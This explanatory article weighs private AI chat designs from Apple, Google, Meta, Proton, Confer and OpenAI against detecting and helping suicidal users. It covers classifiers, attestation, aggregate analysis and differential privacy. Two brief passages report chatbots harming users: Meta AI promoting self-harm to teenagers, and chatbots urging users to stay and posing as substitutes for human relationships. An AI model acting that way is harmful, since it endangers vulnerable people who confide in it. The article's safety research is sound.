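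An employee can't use these weaknesses to casually open someone's chat, as they could with a readable log. The company would have to attack its own system, and many people would probably have to keep quiet about it. That is a large improvement for people worried about curious staff, data thieves or a newspaper's lawyers, but it is less reassuring for someone whose adversary is a government that can pressure the company.

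### The assistants compared

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a user's data not be available to anyone else, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing", and that Apple not keep it for logging or debugging. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the design far better than many others and adds that the promise to leave no trace could hold only if Apple didn't use the system to train models. Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centers, using Nvidia and Intel hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply there, including "non-targetability", meaning an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one user.

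Apple's rules also require the system to use personal data "exclusively for the purpose of fulfilling the user's request". They don't mention suicide, but a literal reading would allow a reply that includes a crisis line and forbid a call to the police. Apple adopted this kind of reply in 2013, when Siri began offering to call a suicide prevention line if someone mentioned suicide.

Google's version runs its Gemini models on the company's own chips. Google says in a technical brief that only attested software runs on the trusted machines and that administrators can't access them. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes the privacy as additional to "our existing AI safeguards", which suggests that the models keep their safety training, but it makes no specific commitment about suicide. The system supports phone features such as Magic Cue, which finds personal information relevant to what is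 on the screen, so people are less likely to confide in it than in a chatbot.

WhatsApp's Private Processing also started with small tools, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta (2025) said the tools must be optional, and people in a sensitive chat must be able to stop others from using AI on its messages. The person in danger may be the user's friend, and a summary of the friend's messages could leave out the one worrying sentence.

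In May 2026, Meta used the same technology for a real chatbot, Incognito Chat. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), nobody, including Meta, can read the conversations. The service doesn't save them, and messages disappear by default. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* notes that WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat but not what they wrote. WABetaInfo reports that two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have audited the underlying system.

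A human reviewer may read an ordinary WhatsApp conversation with Meta AI if the user seems suicidal. No reviewer can read an Incognito Chat, so the user's safety there depends on the chatbot's replies. According to MacRumors (2026), Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the AI will refuse potentially harmful questions and steer the conversation elsewhere. Changing the subject is sensible when someone asks for dangerous details, but it is one of the worst responses to someone who says for the first time that they want to die.

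The closest published test gives some reason to worry. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Meta AI readily promoted suicide and self-harm to teenagers and that its safety systems failed when teenagers were most vulnerable. The group tested ordinary Meta AI nine months before Incognito Chat existed, and Meta may have fixed much of this since. Researchers and Meta's own staff can still repeat the test on Incognito Chat, because they can read both sides of any invented conversation they type in themselves, but they can't find out how often real conversations go wrong.

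Confer is an AI assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, the pseudonymous engineer who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. Goodin (2026) describes it as running entirely on open-source software, including the models, in isolated hardware. Only account holders can read their conversations, and users can verify which software is running. How Confer responds to a suicidal user therefore depends on the open models' training and on any instructions or filters Marlinspike's team adds, which outsiders can inspect.

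Lumo is advertised similarly but works differently. IT Security Guru's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0, doubling down on zero-access encryption* (2026) reports that Proton built it so that "not even Proton can read what users type into it". That is true of the saved history, which Proton stores encrypted with keys that only the user can unlock. But in its own explanation of Lumo's security, Proton says that the model has to receive readable text. The user's device encrypts each message, and Proton's server decrypts it. Proton calls this "user-to-Lumo" encryption rather than "end-to-end encryption". Without isolated hardware, users have to trust Proton not to copy messages while the server is processing them, and a court could in theory order Proton to start copying one person's messages.

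Running a model on one's own computer or phone is the most private option, since it needs no trusted server. Google's Gemini Nano already runs on some phones, though *Google says new cloud-based “Private AI Compute” is just as secure* points out that Nano can't compete with models on large servers. A small model may also be worse at recognizing an indirect hint of suicide. The developer can train the model to suggest a crisis line, and the app can include a classifier, but the user may replace the model or the classifier. The developer also can't fix flaws in how the model responds to suicidal people in copies that have already been downloaded.

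The table shows which stages of protection survive in each design. "Possible" means that the company could do it without changing the privacy design.

| Assistant | Where the text is readable | Response in the conversation | Stored copy | Human review or escalation by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Isolated hardware | Possible | None on the server | Blocked |
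| Google's Private AI Compute | Isolated hardware | Possible | None after the session | Blocked |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Isolated hardware | Yes, but cautious | None | Blocked |
| Confer | Isolated hardware | Possible | Encrypted, only the user can read it | Blocked |
| Lumo | Proton's servers, while it answers | Possible | Encrypted, only the user can read it | Blocked by policy for new messages and by encryption for saved ones |
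| Model on the user's machine | The user's machine | Depends on the model and app | The user decides | Blocked |

### Conversations that leave no evidence

Adom Online's *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot*, a republished BBC report, raises the separate concern that nobody may be able to show that an Incognito Chat conversation contributed to a death if neither Meta nor the user can retrieve it. Computer security expert Alan Woodward told the BBC that what people ask an AI should stay private, but that they rely heavily on it not to mislead them.

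The families suing OpenAI rely heavily on chat logs. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned what she had told ChatGPT only because her best friend found the conversation on her laptop. If she had used Meta's Incognito Chat, they might never have known that she had confided in a chatbot. Meta would also have no transcript to defend itself with, whereas OpenAI had one in the Raine case.

A company can make conversations unreadable to itself without erasing them. Confer and Lumo let users keep a history that only they can unlock. If Meta offered the same choice, users could reread their conversations, show them to a therapist or give them to a lawyer. After a user's death, the family might also be able to read them if they could unlock the phone. It is reasonable for Meta to offer deletion, because some people share a phone with someone they fear. It is harder to defend building deletion into the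 most private mode, because it destroys evidence of the product's mistakes.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI is trying to make conversations unreadable to the company while still allowing some human review. In September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees". Two months later, the company announced a plan for client-side encryption, which would prevent OpenAI from reading conversations but still let a few reviewers see the most serious cases.

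The change from "OpenAI employees" to "OpenAI" matters because, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out about the companies' plans for business customers, "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". Any program that checks a conversation for suicidal intent has to process readable text somewhere, so OpenAI's software would have access even if its staff didn't.

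Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) found the announcement unclear. "Client-side encryption" means that the user's device encrypts data before sending it, but the term doesn't specify who can decrypt the data later. OpenAI could protect only the saved history, as Proton does, or also process new messages in isolated hardware. Only the second approach would come close to preventing OpenAI from accessing a conversation while ChatGPT is answering.

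There is no sign that OpenAI has shipped either version. On 20 October 2026, it began introducing locked chats, which hide chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN. If a user resets a forgotten PIN, the locked chats are lost and OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the feature adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chats. The feature therefore protects chats from someone who picks up the user's phone, but not from OpenAI. OpenAI's security page still describes ordinary encryption, "at rest and in transit".

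OpenAI seems to be working on the harder version. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues in the summary of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without people routinely reading users' data. OpenAI has also advertised a job developing "strict, auditable mechanisms triggered only by harm signals".

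Memory is one obstacle, since features such as ChatGPT's long-term memory require OpenAI to have access to user data, as Axios noted in 2025. The user's device could instead store these memories and send them to the isolated hardware with each new message. This would also preserve warnings from earlier conversations, which improved ChatGPT's responses in OpenAI's tests.

Tetali also lists problems that hardware doesn't solve, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If a classifier wrongly flags a user's account, the user can't easily appeal, because the reviewer can't see the conversation unless the user chooses to share it, as OpenAI proposes for business customers who use its Private Safety Processing. Incidents are harder to deal with. If ChatGPT gave a suicidal user a terrible answer, engineers would learn about it only if the user, or someone with access to the user's device,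 told them.

### Exits for alerts

OpenAI's two promises conflict if it means them literally. If reviewers can read a conversation about a threat to someone's life, then OpenAI had a way to access it. The company might reply that it can't read anything until its software detects a serious threat. That promise is coherent and could be valuable, but it is weaker than "we can't read it", and the people affected by the difference are those likely to write about suicide or violence.

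How much weaker the promise is depends on what leaves the isolated hardware.

| What leaves | What the company could do with it | An accurate promise |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly total of crisis referrals | Report it to a regulator | "We can't read your chats." |
| A category and severity for one account | Restrict the account or contact someone | "We can't read your chats, but we learn if our software thinks you're in danger." |
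| The flagged conversation | Have staff judge it | "We can't read your chats unless our software flags them." |
| Only what the user chooses to send | Help users who ask for it | "We can't read your chats unless you show them to us." |

One compromise is to send only a category, as Private Safety Processing does for businesses. But a label reading "suicide, high severity" next to a person's name is itself sensitive, and it is too little information to act on safely. In the earlier illustration, weeding out false alarms raised the share of correct alerts from 12% to about 71%, but reviewers can't do this if they see only the label. The company would have to ignore the alert, ask the user, or contact someone based on a program that is usually wrong.

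Sending the conversation solves this problem at a greater cost to privacy. The phrase "only serious cases" also says little about how many people it covers, because the software decides what looks serious. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless users each week, and the errors are independent, an ordinary user has a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Even then, with 1.2 billion weekly users, the software would send reviewers the conversations of about 120,000 people a week who had given no sign of danger. (Real errors cluster, so the burden would fall on fewer people, but some of them would have their conversations read again and again.)

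If the user has already chosen a trusted contact, the user's phone could send that person a short message when the isolated software detects danger. OpenAI would not learn what the user wrote or that an alert had gone out. Because nobody would review the alert first, the contact would receive more false alarms, but the chatbot could prevent many of them by first asking the user whether it had understood correctly.

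### Making the exit visible

Attestation can stop the company from hiding the conflict between its promises, though it can't remove the conflict. Suppose OpenAI published the program that runs in the isolated hardware. Researchers could find the part that sends flagged conversations to reviewers and check that conversations couldn't leave the hardware any other way. If OpenAI later extended the rule from threats to life to copyright infringement, the program's fingerprint would change. Users' devices would reject the new version until OpenAI added it to the public list, where researchers could notice it and ask what had changed. Most users would never look at the list, but a few people who checked it carefully could protect everyone, as long as every user gets the same software.

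This is an advantage over an ordinary server, where a company can change what its staff see without anyone outside finding out. It also partly answers Abelson and colleagues' objection to scanning on phones, that governments will demand wider searches once the scanner exists. A government would find it hard to widen the search secretly, though it could still pass a law and do it openly.

Opening the system to outside inspection would only partly show users how it treats their conversations. Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells confidential AI services and so has an interest in the matter, argues that a private ChatGPT would require OpenAI to open its infrastructure to auditors and users, which OpenAI may not want to do. Even if it did, they couldn't tell which sentences a modern classifier would flag by reading the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. Publishing those numbers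 would also let people planning violence practice evading the classifier. If OpenAI published only the classifier's fingerprint, outsiders could see that it had changed but not whether it had become more intrusive.

Independent auditors could test each new version privately and publish its error rates. The isolated software could also keep a signed count of the conversations it had sent to reviewers, and send no more than a fixed number a day. This cap would replace a promise that review is "rare" with a specific limit that users could check, but it would need a way to handle days with unusually many real emergencies.

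Whether human reviewers should receive the conversation itself depends on who is in danger. The case for review is stronger when a user threatens someone else, and a label alone would be a poor basis for calling the police. OpenAI's reviewers could see the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and decided not to report her, and reviewers who saw only "violence, high severity" would have had even less information. When an adult user is a danger only to themselves, a supportive reply, a crisis line and a message to a contact they chose can all work without anyone at the company reading the conversation. OpenAI's plan puts every threat to "someone's life" in one group and doesn't specify whether that includes the user's own.

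## Classifiers designed to reveal little about the user

Software can check a message for signs of suicide risk and change the chatbot's reply, or add one to a count, without anyone at the company learning what the user wrote. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in where the software runs and what information leaves it.

| Method | What the software computes | Who learns what | Stage it serves |
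|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the user's device | A risk score for each message | The user sees a warning | Detection and in-conversation response |
| Classifier beside the model in isolated hardware | A risk score for the conversation | The user gets a different reply | Detection and in-conversation response |
| Computing on encrypted text | A risk score that stays encrypted | Whoever holds the key, normally the user, can read the score | Detection and in-conversation response |
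| Scoring the AI's answers | Whether a reply shows a risky behavior | The company learns how its chatbot behaves | Auditing responses |
| Aggregate analysis | Groups of similar conversations and their sizes | Analysts see descriptions and totals | Counting and auditing |
| Alert from the user's device | A risk score that can trigger a message | A contact the user chose learns of a possible danger | Escalation |

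### Changing only the reply

A classifier on the user's phone can check a message before the phone sends it. This is useful in an encrypted messaging app, but it adds little privacy to an ordinary chatbot, because the phone must then send the same message to the company's server to get an answer.

A classifier that runs beside the model in isolated hardware can be larger than one on a phone and can use the whole conversation. If it detects danger, it changes what the user sees and sends nothing to the company. Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, shows what such a response could look like. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out possibly worrying messages and a slower language model that checks them. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more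 closely for up to five turns.

The banner is separate from Ash's reply, so Ash can keep talking normally to someone who mentions having been suicidal years ago. Showing the banner doesn't require a human reader or a stored transcript, and it would work equally well in isolated hardware.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the server would compute a score that only the user's phone could decrypt. But it is slow, which is why Proton rejected it for its assistant. A related method, which splits the data among three servers that must not collude, has also been slow. In 2023, researchers used this method in a system called PUMA to run a language model with 7 billion parameters, and it took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours. Researchers have since built faster systems.

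A simple classifier needs much less computation than a chatbot, so running it on encrypted data is practical. It can multiply a few thousand numbers that describe the message by fixed weights and add up the results. But the phone first has to turn the message into those numbers, which takes most of the computation, and could then finish the calculation itself. The main reason to involve the server would be to keep the weights secret. If the chatbot has to process the unencrypted message to answer it, encrypting a second copy for the classifier adds no privacy.

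### Scoring the chatbot's answers

A company can also examine only the chatbot's half of the conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) looks for eight risky behaviors in AI replies. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be like a human, for example by having emotions or a body. The others include asking users to stay for the chatbot's sake and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships.

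None of the eight is about suicide, so the method doesn't detect users in danger. It could still detect some of what Laura Reiley believes went wrong for her daughter, who confided in ChatGPT instead of the people around her.

The researchers trained their classifiers on 47,062 replies that AI models wrote in response to invented prompts. The most accurate version uses a simple classifier to select suspicious replies and a language model to make the final decision. On human-labeled replies, its average precision was 86% (about one flag in seven was wrong) and its average recall was 76% (it missed about a quarter of the real cases). These figures are fairly uncertain because only one person did the labeling and some behaviors were rare.

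The software flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of public chatbot conversations, but 14.9% in conversations from a study of people with signs of delusions. After one of the behaviors appeared, it was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. A single flag therefore means much less than a series, but the software can detect a series only if it keeps earlier scores.

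Scoring replies protects users less than it seems to. A reply such as "I'm so sorry you're thinking about ending your life" reveals almost as much as the message it answers, so a company would have to guard replies as carefully as users' own words. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results and deleting them when the company no longer needs them, and warn against using them to judge individual users.

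### Testing with invented users

The most private way to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users is to use fictional ones. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied whether software can grade such tests the way clinicians would. They work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, VERA-MH. AI models played ten fictional people with different levels of risk, some open about it and some evasive, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

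Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge using the same criteria agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81, so it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another.

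The clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply, which these averages don't show. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The AI judges caught between 77% and 85% of what a majority of clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model. A company that relied on such a judge to approve a chatbot would let some dangerous replies through.

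The fictional users weren't very lifelike either. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. Their openness about suicide matched what the researchers intended in only 37% of ratings, which makes VERA-MH a weak test of how chatbots treat people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. None of the characters was under 18. But because the conversations contained no real person's words, the researchers could publish all of them with the ratings and code, so anyone can dispute the results.

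### 20,000 conversations with Ash

Real conversations are a better but less private test. Stamatis and colleagues randomly selected 20,000 conversations with Ash from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They wanted to find cases where both of Ash's safeguards had failed, meaning the classifier hadn't shown its banner and the conversational model hadn't offered crisis resources.

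An AI judge assessed each conversation four times. In the September 2025 batch, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation. That gave the clinicians too much to read, so the researchers required three for the December batch. Psychologists then read the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
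| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but those 800 include hundreds of false flags and conversations the classifier had already caught. Of the 80 confirmed cases that depended on the model alone, it failed in 3, or almost 4%. The classifier did worse, missing 80 of 536 cases, or 15%, even if all 456 conversations it caught were real cases.

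Ash did well overall because its two safeguards, the classifier and the model itself, tended to fail on different conversations. In one conversation, a user referred to self-harm only indirectly, relying on something they had explained earlier. The classifier missed the reference, but the model offered crisis resources based on the earlier explanation.

The AI judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians read another 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in every one. This is encouraging, but with only six cases, the paper's 95% confidence interval for the share of real cases the judge catches runs from 54% to 100%.

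The judge also flagged five conversations in which the clinicians found no risk, so 6 of its 11 flags (55%) were right. That share depends on how common the danger is. About 1% of the conversations in the random sample involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the rate were 0.15%, as in the earlier base-rate example, only about 15% of the flags from a judge with the same error rates would be right.

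Fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations needed a human reader, and the researchers had removed identifying details. They haven't released the transcripts, which protects the users but prevents outsiders from checking the clinicians' decisions. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. People who share their conversations for research may be less distressed, or more trusting, than those who don't.

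### Clio and minimum group sizes

Companies can also study conversations in bulk, without singling anyone out. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's tool for this, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
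3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the totals. In a test on about 19,500 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, but only 84% of those about harmful subjects. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so even a small company could afford something similar.

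Clio could help a company find weaknesses in a suicide classifier. Anthropic used Clio to sort conversations into groups, then compared Claude's rating of how concerning each group was with how often its existing safety classifiers flagged it. This showed that the classifiers often flagged harmless questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A similar comparison might show that a suicide classifier flags song lyrics or misses people who write in Portuguese.

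However, minimum group sizes would hide the rarest failures. If Ash's three failures had formed their own group, Clio would have discarded it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious events. Clio also excludes zero-retention customers.

Clio gives users much less privacy when Anthropic uses it to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes the research version as "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to accounts.

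In 2026, Anthropic ran studies for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR on about 250,000 conversations each, and gave the researchers only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) aren't convinced that this failure rules out an attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, they used a copy of Clio and invented medical chats to show that someone who already knows a few facts about a person can sometimes extract a diagnosis despite the redaction and minimum group sizes. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical.

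Subtraction can also reveal a withheld number. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that exactly one conversation showed it.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy prevents this kind of inference with a mathematical guarantee. The company adds random noise to a number before publishing it, so that the result would look nearly the same whether or not any one person was in the data. The privacy parameter, written ε, sets how close "nearly" is. For any possible result,

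probability with the person included ≤ e^ε × probability with the person left out,

and the same holds with the two reversed. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose a company referred 1,200 users to a crisis line last year and counts each of them once, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 1. The company chooses ε = 0.5 and draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes small errors much more likely than large ones.

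- The scale of the noise is 1 / 0.5 = 2.
- Its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

The published total will be within 6 of the true total about 95% of the time. A regulator might see 1,197 or 1,204, but the difference would not affect policy.

Suppose an employer suspects that one of its workers is among the 1,200 and already knows who else is. The employer could work out from the exact total whether the worker is included. With the noisy total, an employer who initially thought the chance was 50% could never become more than 62% sure. The noise also prevents anyone from using the total to find the worker and help.

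The noise grows quickly if one person can affect the count many times. Under California's SB 243, companies report the number of referrals, not the number of people referred. If a company allowed for up to 100 referrals per user, the standard deviation would rise to about 283, almost a quarter of the total. Counting each person once would solve this, but the state would have to accept a different number from the one specified in the law.

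Detailed breakdowns are another problem, because noise that is negligible for a whole state would obscure the figure for a town with three referrals. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy guarantee. If the company published a total every month at ε = 0.5, someone who appeared in all 12 would have a combined ε of 6, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 400.

Somebody also has to calculate the true total before adding the noise. Users who don't trust the company could have their phones randomize each yes-or-no answer before sending it. But with a million users and the same ε, the estimate's standard deviation would be nearly 2,000, more than the 1,200 the company is trying to count. Isolated hardware would work better, because it could add up the true answers and release only the noisy total.

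Google already applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that resembles Clio but has a formal privacy guarantee. The system adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to its counts, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares such systems. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They kept the total ε to at most 0.04, which is very strict, and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They still obtained roughly 800 groups without looking at any images or prompts. Suicidal disclosures are much rarer than requests for pictures, so a study of them would yield less detail at the same level of privacy.

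### Checking a classifier whose inputs nobody may read

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that Clio's errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. A suicide classifier running in isolated hardware has the same problem, so auditors can only combine several partial checks.

Outsiders can start by typing invented conversations into the live service and seeing whether a crisis line appears. Remote attestation can then show that the version they tested is the one everybody uses, if the company maintains its public record of software versions. In May 2026, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public logs for the system behind Meta's Incognito Chat. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* says the firm reported that 30 had never advanced beyond their first stage and 10 had never started. This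 casts doubt on whether outsiders could verify that Meta couldn't read the chats, though it doesn't mean that Meta could.

Passing a test on invented conversations doesn't guarantee good results on real ones. Akpinar and colleagues prefer invented and public conversations to having staff read users' chats, but warn that a classifier's probability estimates may not carry over to real traffic. Volunteers could donate conversations, as Ash's users did, but many would be needed. If 0.15% of conversations are real cases, clinicians would have to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 of them. An AI judge can select likely cases for the clinicians, but they won't see the ones it misses.

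Totals with added noise can still reveal a sudden fault. If weekly crisis referrals fell from 1,200 to 900 just after a software update, the drop would be too large for the noise to explain, and engineers would know to test the new version. They still wouldn't know which users should have been referred but weren't.

### Sending help

The user's phone could send an alert to a contact they chose, without informing the chatbot company. The phone network or messaging service may still see that a message was sent.

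No staff review the alert first, so false alarms go straight to the contact. In the random sample, Ash's AI judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations that contained no risk. At that rate, and if the errors were independent, someone who had 100 harmless conversations would have a 57% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. After a few false alarms, the contact could start to ignore the alerts.

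The phone could reduce the problem by showing the user the message and giving them a few minutes to cancel it. iPhones already do something similar after a severe car crash. Unless the user cancels, the phone calls emergency services and then messages the user's emergency contacts. A user who wants to hide the danger could cancel, but someone who can't respond would still get help. People could decide while they are well whether the phone should send the message if they don't answer.

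This design can fail without anyone noticing, for example if the phone is off or the contact is asleep. A company that never learned of the alert can't follow up, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could in principle look at a case again.

An ambulance crew needs a name, a location and some reason to believe the danger is real. The user's phone could send these details without involving the chatbot company, but the dispatcher and possibly the police would learn them. Encryption and noise can't prevent this, because rescuers have to know whom they are looking for. A company can respond to suicidal users, count its referrals and audit its software while learning very little about any individual. When help has to be sent, someone must learn who is in danger, but the user can often choose beforehand who will be told.
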